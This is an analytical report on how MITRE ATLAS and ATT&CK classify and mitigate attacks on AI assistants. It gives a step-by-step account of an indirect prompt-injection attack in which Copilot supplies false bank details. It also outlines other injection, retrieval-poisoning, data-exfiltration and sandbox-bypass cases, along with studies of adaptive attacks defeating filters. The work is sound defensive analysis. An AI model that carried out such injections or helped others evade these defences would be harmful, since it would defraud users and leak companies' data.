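A category for autonomous attacks would be most useful to AI providers, who can see the prompts and tool calls. A victim sees only fast activity on its network and usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent chose each step. For most companies, guidance on detecting quick sequences of known techniques would probably help more.

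### What the banned accounts cannot show

The study covers only people who used Claude and were caught, so it leaves out attackers who hid their purpose well or ran an open model on their own computers. Selecting accounts with enough detail may also have favoured people who made many requests, which would raise the typical number of techniques.

The figures record what people asked Claude to do, which may be only part of an attack. Many attackers may move between computers by hand or with older tools, so the low share for lateral movement doesn't mean that they seldom do it. The study is therefore not a reliable ranking of the techniques that companies face.

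The study also cannot show how much AI helped, because it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase from 33% to 56%. Changes in Claude or in the choice of accounts could also have contributed. The increase occurred within a selected group and may not hold for attackers in general.

All 13,873 actions fitted an existing ATT&CK category, even though version 18 had no entry for prompt injection. This is good evidence that the conventional matrix can describe the individual steps of attacks carried out with AI, though it is weaker than it looks because a team looking for ATT&CK techniques may overlook actions that ATT&CK doesn't name. We can also learn almost nothing from it about attacks on companies' own AI systems, because the team was studying people who misused Claude.

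### Known methods at higher speed

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC likewise said that the attacks it had seen from people using AI agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

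Google's analysts agree about the methods but put more weight on the speed. enikos.gr's *Google* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, their chief analyst, said attackers exploit unfixed flaws much faster and on a much larger scale. Some attackers let AI systems read new software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack on it, without human involvement. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on machine-speed intrusions that use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks designed for security testing. Google sells an AI product to counter such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the NCSC, which has no such product, also found that attacks had become faster.

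These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. If the steps in an attack are familiar, existing mitigations still apply, but a company has less time to use them. Installing updates monthly was always risky, and it is riskier when an attacker can turn an update into a working attack within days or hours. ATT&CK lists software updates as a mitigation, but teams have to work out how soon to install them.

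The NCSC's reassurance applies to attacks with AI. It doesn't extend to prompt injection, which no software update removes.

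## What does one attack look like in both matrices?

In August 2024, researchers from Zenity demonstrated an attack in which Microsoft 365 Copilot gives an employee false bank details for a supplier. The attack combines ordinary payment fraud with methods that work only against AI, so it shows where each matrix is useful. MITRE dates the case 8 August and classes it as an exercise, not an incident. The researchers got Copilot to present an outsider's account as the supplier's, but the payment is hypothetical, so the exercise doesn't show how often a finance department would pay without checking.

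Microsoft replied at the time that it was investigating and continuously improving its systems. MITRE's record includes that reply but no specific fix. Zenity's team said Microsoft first blocked the exact prompts they had used. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described broader defences against indirect prompt injection, including separating untrusted text from instructions, detecting malicious prompts, and blocking known methods of extracting data. Blocking data extraction would not stop the bank-details attack, which only inserts false information.

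### The attack in 14 steps

MITRE divides the attack as follows:

1. The researchers find out that Copilot indexes every email that reaches an inbox, even if the recipient never opens it.
2. They use Copilot themselves to develop the attack.
3. They question Copilot and study its answers to learn which symbols and labels separate the parts of its prompt.
4. In the same way, they learn the names of its internal functions, including the one that searches company data.
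5. They write a passage that gives their own bank details as the supplier's, worded to match what an employee would ask before making a payment.
6. They write instructions for Copilot and revise them by trial and error on a separate copy of the product.
7. They email the passage and the instructions to an employee of the target company.
8. They disguise the malicious part of the email so that the employee won't notice it.
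9. Copilot's software adds the email to the collection it searches.
10. The employee asks for the supplier's bank details and the software retrieves the email. The labels from step 3 make the passage look like an extract from a real document.
11. Copilot follows the instructions in the email.
12. As instructed, it relies on this email alone and ignores whatever else its search has found.
13. It gives the false details with a citation in its usual format, which makes the answer look trustworthy.
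14. The employee pays the attacker.

After sending the email, the attacker has nothing left to do. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers did not have to break into any email account. In the talk's slides, Bargury (2024) reduces the attack to a way in, control over Copilot's instructions, and a way to cause harm. Bargury calls the result "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program on someone else's computer.

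### The same steps in ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE's record of the case contains only ATLAS labels, so the ATT&CK columns below are a judgement based on what each entry covers. "Loose" means the entry describes only part of the step. The middle column uses ATT&CK version 19, the last before version 20.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Closest entry in ATT&CK before version 20 | Entry in version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
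| 1. Learn what Copilot indexes | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Gather Victim Host Information (loose) | Unchanged |
| 2. Use Copilot | AI-Enabled Product or Service | None | None |
| 3. Learn its symbols and labels | Special Character Sets | None | None |
| 4. Learn its function names | System Instruction Keywords | None | None |
| 5. Write the false details | Retrieval Content Crafting | Generate Content | Unchanged |
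| 6. Write and test the instructions | LLM Prompt Crafting | Develop Capabilities (loose) | Unchanged |
| 7. Send the email | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Phishing (loose) | Unchanged |
| 8. Disguise the text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Obfuscated Files or Information | Unchanged |
| 9. Get the email into the collection | RAG Poisoning | None | None |
| 10. Imitate a real document | False RAG Entry Injection | Masquerading (loose) | Unchanged |
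| 11. Redirect the model | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Exploit Public-Facing Application (loose) | Indirect Prompt Injection |
| 12. Restrict its search | AI Agent Tool Invocation | None | None |
| 13. Fake the citation | Citation Manipulation | Social Engineering (loose) | Unchanged |
| 14. Take the payment | Financial Harm | Financial Theft | Unchanged |

Version 19 describes three steps well: writing the false details, disguising the text and taking the money. MITRE added Generate Content only in April 2026, so an analyst who recorded the case in August 2024 would have had two good matches.

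In step 7, Copilot's answer deceives the employee rather than the email doing so, which means the obvious label, phishing, can mislead an investigator. None of the four phishing sub-techniques fits, since they cover attachments, links, messages through other services and phone calls. A team that files the case as phishing may ask why the employee trusted a strange email, when the employee actually trusted the company's own assistant.

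Five steps have no reasonable match in ATT&CK. This does little harm for steps 2 to 4, because the attacker can prepare out of the victim's sight. The gap at step 9 is more serious, because an analyst who uses only ATT&CK could correct the payment and close the case while the email stayed in the collection, where it could affect the answer the next time the employee asks about that supplier.

Version 20 changes only the row for step 11, but that row shows why a trusted assistant gave a false answer. The other new entry, Direct Prompt Injection, applies at most to the researchers' own tests in step 6.

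### Is the comparison fair to ATT&CK?

ATLAS has a label for every step partly because MITRE wrote many of the labels with this attack in mind. Nine of the 14 labels came from Zenity Labs, which also supplied the case. The match is therefore weak evidence that the labels would suit other attacks.

A case from other researchers is a better test. PromptArmor, a security company, showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant reveal a private access key. When the victim asked for the key, the assistant retrieved the message and produced a link that would send the key to the attacker. MITRE describes this attack in eight steps, five of which have the same labels as steps in the Copilot case. Three of those five labels came from Zenity, so at least some of the new techniques apply beyond the original attack.

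Payment fraud through Copilot can also fit ATT&CK well. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), from a company that sells email security, describes a simulation in which attackers already control a chief executive's mailbox. They ask Copilot about pending transfers and find one of $247,500 awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafts an email in the executive's style that asks the finance team to change the recipient's account. ATT&CK covers the main steps with the techniques Valid Accounts, Internal Spearphishing and Financial Theft. Copilot does what the account's apparent owner asks, so the attack involves no prompt injection.

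Both attacks use the same assistant to divert a payment, and a brief report might describe them in the same words. To choose the right labels, an analyst has to know whether the attacker controlled an employee's account or only sent an email.

### Where two analysts could disagree

Before version 20 of ATT&CK, analysts mapped prompt injection to different techniques. In *M365 Copilot Prompt Injection & Jailbreak*, Pchelnikau put it under Exploit Public-Facing Application. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommended four other techniques for indirect prompt injection in general: Command and Scripting Interpreter, Phishing, Obfuscated Files or Information, and Data from Cloud Storage.

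Pchelnikau's example was EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched it on its own servers in 2025. A second entry on the same website, SERVTEP's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, lists the same technique. Both entries include the tactic Initial Access, but one adds Privilege Escalation and the other adds Collection and Exfiltration, so a count of attacks by tactic would depend on which entry was used.

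The problem remains even in a dedicated AI matrix. In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a malicious prompt that spreads by email between AI assistants. Much like the bank-details attack, it reaches its victim through an email that an assistant stores and later retrieves. MITRE added both cases to ATLAS on the same day in March 2025, but their current labels differ.

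| What happens | Label in the Copilot case | Label in the Morris II case |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers test their prompts | LLM Prompt Crafting | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
| The email arrives | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The assistant's software stores the email | RAG Poisoning | AI Agent Tool Invocation (the same step) |
| The model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered |

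The last difference is defensible because the assistant in Morris II drafts replies to incoming mail automatically, whereas Copilot waits for a question. It is harder to see why the Copilot case counts as RAG Poisoning and Morris II does not, when MITRE describes the Morris II email as compromising the retrieval system. A defender who searched ATLAS for examples of RAG Poisoning would miss Morris II.

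Step 12 of the Copilot case is also open to dispute. MITRE classifies it as AI Agent Tool Invocation under Privilege Escalation, although the attacker gains no new permissions and only narrows a search the employee started. The technique's old name, LLM Plugin Compromise, fit the step better because the researchers did interfere with Copilot's search function. Another analyst could reasonably treat step 12 as part of the prompt injection and count 13 steps.

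The researchers' terms also differ from MITRE's. Bargury calls the takeover of Copilot's instructions a jailbreak, while MITRE's ATLAS record lists no jailbreak. This fits MITRE's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection, but a company comparing the slides with the record might think they describe two different attacks.

These disagreements matter most when someone counts reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top 10 if the ranking depended only on recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop these attacks, which leaves fewer clear examples in public databases. Inconsistent labels could also lower the count, because a search for prompt injection won't find a case that someone filed as phishing. Measuring this effect would require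 rereading the original reports.

Version 20 should make new ATT&CK reports easier to compare, at least for the injection step, but it doesn't relabel the reports companies have already written. If figures from after October 2026 show more prompt injection than earlier ones, some of the apparent growth will probably come from the new entries. An analyst can help later readers by describing what happened in plain words beside each label, as MITRE does in its case studies. Without those descriptions, readers couldn't see the disagreement over Morris II.

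### What evidence would the attack leave?

The first six steps may leave no trace at the target company. Microsoft might have records of the questions the researchers asked their own copy of Copilot, but it would have little reason to connect them with a later victim. From step 7 onwards, the evidence would be spread across several records.

| Record | What it could show | Steps | Who usually holds it |
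|---|---|---|---|
| Mail log and the stored email | Who sent the email and when, and the text inside it | 7–8 | Email administrators or the security team |
| Retrieval log | Which emails and files the search returned for the employee's question | 9, 10 and 12 | The assistant's provider, with whatever access it gives the customer |
| Model input and output | The employee's question, the retrieved text, and the answer with its citation | 10–13 | The provider, and the customer's AI or compliance administrators |
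| Payment record | The account that received the money, and who approved the transfer | 14 | The finance department and the bank |

ATLAS recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, which can help identify malicious prompts, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data. Here the log would have to include the retrieved email, because the employee's question is harmless and the answer looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the supplier's real account.

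An investigation would probably start when the supplier asks why the money hasn't arrived and finance checks the payment record. The record would show that an authorised employee had paid an unfamiliar account, which could look like carelessness or internal fraud. If the company has kept Copilot's answer, it can confirm that the employee relied on the assistant. The retrieval log would link the answer to a particular email, and the mail log would show where that email came from.

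Without a retrieval log, investigators could still search the employee's mailbox for the account number, which appears in both the payment record and the malicious email. They would have to include unopened and deleted messages. The email may have arrived weeks before the employee asked about the supplier, so the company needs to keep mail records at least that long. It also needs to know in advance who can obtain Copilot's records from Microsoft.

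## How does a technique lead to a mitigation?

After matching an attack to techniques, an analyst looks for what would have stopped it. As in ATT&CK, MITRE links each ATLAS mitigation to the techniques it addresses. The July 2026 ATLAS data file contains 37 mitigations, which are general descriptions rather than instructions. Of the 101 techniques, 30 have no linked mitigation.

### From technique to control in five steps

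In one example from ATLAS, researchers searched a company's website for support addresses that an AI agent might be answering. They emailed one with an instruction to reply to a different address, and when the reply arrived there, they knew an agent had read the email. With further prompts, they learned that the agent could read a file of customer account owners and search the company's Salesforce customer database. A final email made the agent retrieve the whole file and every customer record and send them to the researchers.

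A team planning such an agent could take these steps before switching it on:

1. Describe the system, including what the agent reads, who can write to those sources and what its tools can reach. Here, anyone who knows the address can write to the agent, each incoming email starts it, and its tools reach every customer record.
2. Select the techniques that apply. They include the triggered form of LLM Prompt Injection, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.
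3. Read off the linked mitigations. The exfiltration technique has eight, among them three kinds of permission setting, human approval and logging.
4. Turn each useful mitigation into a concrete control with an owner. "AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration" could become a rule that the database tool returns only the record of the customer whose ticket is open. The database administrator would own it.
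5. Record what remains exposed. Someone who takes over a customer's mailbox could still get that customer's record, but not everybody else's.

For the third step, Cunningham and Dotter describe a newer aid, the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which lets users explore and query the links interactively.

Not every linked mitigation will suit the system. One of the eight restricts an agent's tools whenever untrusted data enters its prompt. Every customer email is untrusted, so blocking every tool would stop the support agent from doing its job. MITRE allows for this by making the restriction depend on the possible consequences. The team might let the agent look up a record freely but require a person's approval before it sends a file.

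Most of the work is in the fourth step, because the descriptions attached to the links often lack detail. For five techniques, MITRE repeats the same statement that guidelines can instruct the model to refuse unsafe inputs. A team could copy that statement into a spreadsheet without changing its product. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, makes the measure more definite by testing the guidelines against prompt injection automatically each time developers build the software, which means somebody has to keep the test running.

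MITRE's category labels help identify who should own a mitigation. MITRE labels 17 of the mitigations as technical measures for AI, 12 as conventional security measures and 7 as policy. The AI Red Team mitigation has all three labels. The people who build the AI system will probably own most of the technical AI measures, and the security team will probably own most of the conventional ones.

The record of each control should also state what the control covers. In another ATLAS case, researchers studied Claude Code Action, which lets Claude respond to events in a software project on GitHub. Commands could run in an isolated environment with the credentials removed, but Claude's built-in tool for reading files ran outside it. An injected prompt got Claude to use that tool to read an access key. A record that said only "sandboxing in place" would have been true but misleading, so the team should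 list the tools that the sandbox covers.

### The 37 mitigations in ATLAS

The table groups the mitigations by what they act on. Some names are shortened.

| Group | Number | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its inputs and its outputs | 10 | Generative AI Guardrails; Generative AI Guidelines; Generative AI Model Alignment; Deepfake Detection; and six for predictive AI: output obfuscation, model hardening, ensembles, multi-sensor fusion, input restoration and adversarial input detection |
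| Agents and their tools | 7 | Permissions for privileged agents, for single-user agents and for tools; Restrict Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data; Memory Hardening; Segmentation of Agent Components; Input and Output Validation |
| Human approval | 1 | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |
| Data and supply chain | 8 | Sanitize Training Data; Validate AI Model; Restrict Library Loading; Code Signing; Verify AI Artifacts; Vulnerability Scanning; AI Bill of Materials; Maintain AI Dataset Provenance |
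| Access, secrecy and usage limits | 8 | Limit Public Release of Information; Limit Model Artifact Release; access controls for models and data at rest and in production; Encrypt Sensitive Information; AI Model Distribution Methods; limits on queries and on computing resources |
| Logging | 1 | AI Telemetry Logging |
| Training and testing | 2 | User Training; AI Red Team |

The three measures for generative AI in the first group are easy to confuse. Alignment changes the model through training, so it is mostly the provider's job. Guidelines are instructions in the prompt, such as an order to treat retrieved text as untrusted. Guardrails are separate checks around the model that can block a prompt, a retrieved document, an answer or a tool call. A company that rents its model can write guidelines and add guardrails but has little influence over alignment.

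MITRE's advice on defence has lagged behind its descriptions of attacks. MITRE added LLM Prompt Injection to ATLAS in October 2023 but did not add the entries for guardrails, guidelines and alignment until March 2025. The entries on agent permissions and human approval followed in October 2025, two years after the technique for misusing a chatbot's add-ons. Defenders already knew about limiting permissions, but a team relying on ATLAS in 2024 would have found little about how to do so for agents.

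Only four of the mitigations have a link to a counterpart in ATT&CK: Restrict Library Loading, Encrypt Sensitive Information, Code Signing and User Training. Vulnerability Scanning has none, although ATT&CK also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities. A team that already uses ATT&CK therefore needs to compare the two lists by hand to avoid paying for the same measure twice.

### What MITRE links to prompt injection

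LLM Prompt Injection has seven linked mitigations. The third column below is a judgement about what each one can do.

| Mitigation | What it involves | Effect | Linked to the indirect form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Users must prove who they are | Prevents some direct attacks | No |
| Generative AI Guardrails | Separate checks block suspicious text or actions | Prevents some attacks, limits the damage from others | No |
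| Generative AI Guidelines | The prompt tells the model how to treat outside text | Prevents some attacks | No |
| Generative AI Model Alignment | Training makes the model more resistant | Prevents some attacks | No |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components | Software outside the agent checks what passes between it, its tools and its data | Prevents some attacks, limits the damage from others | Yes |
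| AI Telemetry Logging | The system records prompts, answers and tool use | Reveals attacks | Yes |
| AI Red Team | Testers attack the system with permission | Reveals weaknesses before an attack | Yes |

The entry for indirect prompt injection lists three mitigations, two of which prevent nothing by themselves. It doesn't link to guardrails, which looks like an oversight because MITRE says that guardrails can check retrieved documents for malicious instructions. It also leaves out access controls, which makes more sense because an indirect attacker needs no account. But MITRE doesn't link access controls to direct prompt injection either, where they would help most. Until MITRE fills such gaps, defenders should read the main prompt injection entry as well as the one for the sub-technique.

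None of the seven mitigations is mainly about what an agent is allowed to do. MITRE links permissions and human approval to AI Agent Tool Invocation, which has 12 mitigations, more than any other technique. This is logical, because narrow permissions only limit the damage after an injection. Yet David C of the NCSC recommends limiting the damage this way, and many readers will look up "prompt injection" first, stop there and miss these mitigations.

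The case studies help with this problem because they record which step led to which. In one attack on ChatGPT, an injected email led to planted memories and the misuse of connected services. A defender can use these records to find the techniques that tend to follow an injection, then read the mitigations for those too. For planted memories, MITRE recommends Memory Hardening, which includes recording where each memory came from and keeping earlier versions that a team can restore.

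### Techniques with no linked mitigation

In ATLAS, 30 techniques have no mitigation linked to their main entry, though two of them have one linked to a sub-technique. Another three have only logging or red teaming as mitigations. About a third of the techniques therefore have nothing linked to the main entry that would prevent them or limit their effect.

Six of the 30 belong to Reconnaissance or Resource Development, where attackers mostly prepare out of the defender's sight. Several others are conventional methods. A defender should treat them differently from one another, as the examples below show.

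| Technique | Likely reason for the missing link | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Attackers can practise on their own copy of a product | Very little |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | It is a conventional technique | Use the mitigations in ATT&CK |
| LLM Response Rendering | Probably a gap in ATLAS | Let the chat program load images only from approved addresses |
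| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Probably a gap in ATLAS | Review each tool before installing it and again after every update |

In LLM Response Rendering, an image link carries private data to the attacker. ATLAS describes a relevant control in a case study of Google's chatbot Bard, which had a policy restricting where its web page could load images from. A researcher got around the policy by receiving the data through a script on a Google-owned domain that the policy allowed. A defender who looks only at the links to mitigations will miss both this control and the lesson about how narrow its list of approved addresses has to be.

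The lack of listed mitigations for AI Agent Tool Poisoning is more worrying because MITRE grades the technique as realized. MITRE does give some relevant advice under neighbouring techniques, such as having the online registries where developers publish agent tools scan them for malicious code. The company that installs a tool also needs its own checks, and a way to find and remove installed copies, since these can remain malicious after the registry has withdrawn the package.

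If a technique has no listed mitigation in ATT&CK, that suggests it is impossible to prevent. In ATLAS, the mitigation may be missing because it is listed in ATT&CK instead, or because nobody has linked one yet. Marking the techniques that MITRE considers impractical to prevent would save each team from guessing why a mitigation is missing.

### Which controls would stop the bank-details attack?

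The table applies the procedure to the attack in which Copilot gives an employee a false account number. The mitigations come from MITRE, but the controls and owners are suggestions. Microsoft may already have some of these controls.

| Step | Linked mitigations | Concrete control | Owner | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn what Copilot indexes | Limit Public Release of Information | None practical for a customer | None | Attackers can study their own copy |
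| 2. Use Copilot | AI Telemetry Logging | Watch for accounts that repeatedly probe it | Microsoft | Careful attackers look like ordinary customers |
| 3–4. Learn its labels and functions | Guardrails and access controls | Filter answers that reveal them | Microsoft | Attackers may infer them from other answers |
| 5. Write the false details | Guardrails | None until the email arrives | None | The attacker does this elsewhere |
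| 6. Write and test the instructions | None | None practical for a customer | None | The attacker does this elsewhere |
| 7. Send the email | None | Keep email from unknown senders out of Copilot's search, if the product allows it | Email administrators | A supplier's hacked mailbox is a known sender |
| 8. Disguise the text | Guardrails, AI Red Team | Scan incoming email for hidden text | Email security team | New disguises, or text left visible |
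| 9. Get the email into the collection | Guardrails, AI Red Team | Reject emails that contain instructions to a model | Microsoft | Instructions in unfamiliar wording |
| 10. Imitate a real document | Guardrails | Remove Copilot's own labels from retrieved text | Microsoft | Variants that the filter doesn't recognise |
| 11. Redirect the model | Logging, validation and AI Red Team, plus four on the main entry | Store the retrieved text with each answer | Microsoft and the compliance team | The record helps only afterwards |
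| 12. Restrict its search | Twelve, including permissions and human approval | Stop retrieved text from changing how Copilot uses its search results | Microsoft | The false details may still rank first |
| 13. Fake the citation | None | Have ordinary software add the citation and mark emails from outside | Microsoft | Employees may ignore the mark |
| 14. Take the payment | None | Confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file | Finance department | Somebody in a hurry may skip the call |

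Ten of the 14 steps have a linked mitigation. MITRE links guardrails directly to seven of those ten, and all seven might depend on one filter. If that filter accepts the email, several defences that appear separate fail together. A team should therefore count the controls it has installed rather than the steps that have a linked mitigation.

One kind of guardrail compares the model's answer with its sources to catch unsupported claims. It could approve the false account number, because the retrieved email supports it. The check would work only if it compared the number with a record that outsiders can't change, such as the finance department's list of suppliers.

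Step 12 has the most mitigations, but few of them fit the bank-details attack. Copilot needs no access beyond the employee's own, so narrower permissions would make little difference unless they kept it out of the mailbox altogether. Human approval wouldn't help much either, because the employee asked for the search and would approve it. These measures would have been much more useful for the support agent, which sent data out through a tool, than for this attack, where the harmful output is a sentence that a person believes.

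The phone call to a known number is probably the best single control. It works equally well whether the false details come from a forged invoice or a criminal on the phone. ATLAS mentions it only under User Training for Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, where MITRE recommends checking sensitive requests through an independent channel. An analyst who starts from the sub-technique Financial Harm, the label for step 14, won't find it. MITRE could fix this by linking the same advice to Financial Harm.

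ATLAS uses the term "source authorization" for restricting who can add material to the searchable collection. The term appears in the text linking AI Red Team to RAG Poisoning, where MITRE suggests that testers plant controlled malicious content and use the results to improve such controls. Source authorization would be easier to find as a separate mitigation, and a team can restrict the sources before running any tests.

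### What ATLAS offers for detection

The defensive content of the two matrices differs most in detection. Much of MITRE's work on ATT&CK version 18 went into this area, and SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the defensive changes were the most significant in that release. The table compares MITRE's counts for ATT&CK version 20 with the July file for ATLAS.

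| | ATT&CK, October 2026 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 706 | 178 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 37 |
| Detection strategies | 703 | 0 |
| Analytics | 1,770 | 0 |
| Data components (kinds of record to collect) | 106 | 0 |

ATT&CK has nearly as many detection strategies as it has techniques and sub-techniques combined. The ATLAS file connects techniques to tactics, mitigations, case studies and sub-techniques, but it has no separate entries for detection methods.

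MITRE's main aid to detection is AI Telemetry Logging, a mitigation it links to nine techniques and nine sub-techniques. Besides a model's inputs and outputs, MITRE recommends recording an agent's identity, intermediate steps, data access and tool use. The list is sound, but for tool calls MITRE says only that logging can help to detect malicious ones, so each team has to work out what a malicious call looks like. MITRE does not link RAG Poisoning to logging, even though a record of retrieved documents would be the obvious way to trace a planted one.

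A few technique descriptions also include advice on detection. In AI Service Web Interface, malware opens a public AI assistant in a browser and uses it to pass messages to and from the attacker. The traffic goes to a trusted website and needs no access key, so MITRE directs defenders to look at browser automation, the content of prompts and the addresses the assistant fetches. Advice like this could become an analytic, but defenders have to read the description to find it.

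Teams can write their own analytics on the model of those in ATT&CK. One for the bank-details attack might link four events:

1. Copilot retrieves an email from outside the company that nobody has opened.
2. Its answer contains a bank account number.
3. The number differs from the one in the supplier record.
4. An employee starts a payment to the new account.

The first two events could happen innocently whenever a supplier emails an invoice. The third should trigger a warning to the employee, and the fourth a hold on the payment. The main difficulty is organisational, because the retrieval log and the supplier record usually belong to different departments. ATLAS would be more useful if MITRE published analytics of this kind, even rough ones, because every company with a similar assistant now has to develop its own.

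### D3FEND has no defences for indirect prompt injection

MITRE's D3FEND, which the US National Security Agency funds, instead connects attacks with defences through digital artefacts, such as files or network traffic. It describes which artefacts an attack touches and which defensive methods act on them. If an attack creates a file, for example, defenders can use D3FEND to find methods for analysing or removing files, even if nobody has linked those methods to the attack by hand.

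The method works only if somebody has entered the artefacts. MITRE's page for indirect prompt injection listed none in August 2026 and still none on 25 October, so a defender who starts there gets no suggested defences. Some suitable artefacts seem obvious, such as the email or web page that carries the instructions, and linking those would at least lead defenders to existing methods for inspecting messages and documents. The catalogue would also have to include prompts, agent memories and tool calls before defenders could find many AI-specific defences this way.

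### From ATLAS to an auditor's checklist

For organisations that must also satisfy an auditor, MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* combines ATLAS with NIST standards, including SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. The report is meant to ensure that security assessments identify AI-specific threats and address them systematically.

One ATLAS threat to the support agent is AI Agent Tool Invocation. One of its mitigations is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, which corresponds to the SP 800-53 control Least Privilege (AC-6). That control applies to software acting on a user's behalf as well as to the user, so it can cover an agent. The company would meet it by restricting the database tool to one customer's record at a time. An assessor could inspect that setting, then ask the agent for another customer's record and check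 that the tool does not return it.

Supply-chain threats should be just as easy to connect to mitigations. MITRE warns that AI systems often rely on outside software and ready-made models that may contain hidden flaws or malicious code. Auditors have long asked where software came from and whether anyone has altered it, and they can ask the same about a model.

An organisation can meet a control and still be open to the attack that led an assessor to that control. In the bank-details attack, Copilot could satisfy Least Privilege because it needs to read only the mailbox of the employee who asks the question, and an auditor's checklist would show a pass. The team's own record should also show that an outsider can put text into the mailbox, and that the finance department's phone call is what protects the payment.

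## How well do mitigations for prompt injection work?

ATLAS lists seven mitigations for prompt injection but doesn't rate their effectiveness. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies tested most of the main types. Mitigations that try to stop a model from following malicious text often failed against determined attackers, although recent models resist much better than older ones. Limiting what a model can do after it follows such text worked better, though in some cases it greatly reduced usefulness.

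### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences. Probabilistic defences, such as a filter that looks for suspicious emails, make attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. For example, if a chat program never loads images from outside addresses, an attacker who controls the model's answer still can't use an image link to send out private data.

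A deterministic defence guarantees only that the specific outcome it blocks will not happen. Microsoft blocked leaks through images after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and took similar steps against other routes, such as certain untrusted links. These measures would not stop an agent from emailing the same data. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically is an unsolved research problem.

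A probabilistic defence with a low failure rate may still fail too often for a system that reads a lot of outside text, because attackers can keep trying.

### Why the attackers in a test should adapt

Developers have usually tested their defences on a fixed list of attacks. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks, such as paying a bill, while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. Testing on a fixed list measures how well a defence copes with existing attacks, but real attackers can see what fails and try something else.

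*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. The researchers had ample computing power and tailored their attacks to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

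These results describe a worst case. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker, automated attacker that learned only whether its attempts had worked and had six rounds to improve each attack. The paper tested ten defences on five models. The table shows four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time.

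| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters the input | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters the input | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. DRIFT did far better against the adaptive attacks, but a team choosing between the two from the fixed results would have picked PIGuard.

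### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft's Spotlighting is a way of showing a model which text came from outside. It has three forms:

- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special symbol throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code that the model can read, such as Base64.

In each form, the developer also instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. With datamarking, the CV that contains a hidden instruction would reach the recruitment model with a symbol between all its words, including those in the hidden instruction. The model could then identify the instruction as the candidate's text. But it could still follow the instruction, so Spotlighting is probabilistic.

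On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and a related method that repeats the user's request after the outside text. Their adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Marking text adds little overhead, so it may be worth using against careless attackers, but it doesn't justify recording prompt injection as covered.

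### Input filters

A filter is usually a separate model that classifies text before the main model acts on it. Microsoft trained its version, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. A filter is easy to add to an existing product because the main model stays the same.

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

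Some filters block too much. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and ProtectAI removed harmless content that agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks on every model, even when nobody was attacking. A company that installed such a filter might soon loosen it after complaints from staff, which would weaken the protection further.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model on many injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 this way, using automatically generated attacks. It reported that attacks succeeded less often, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker.

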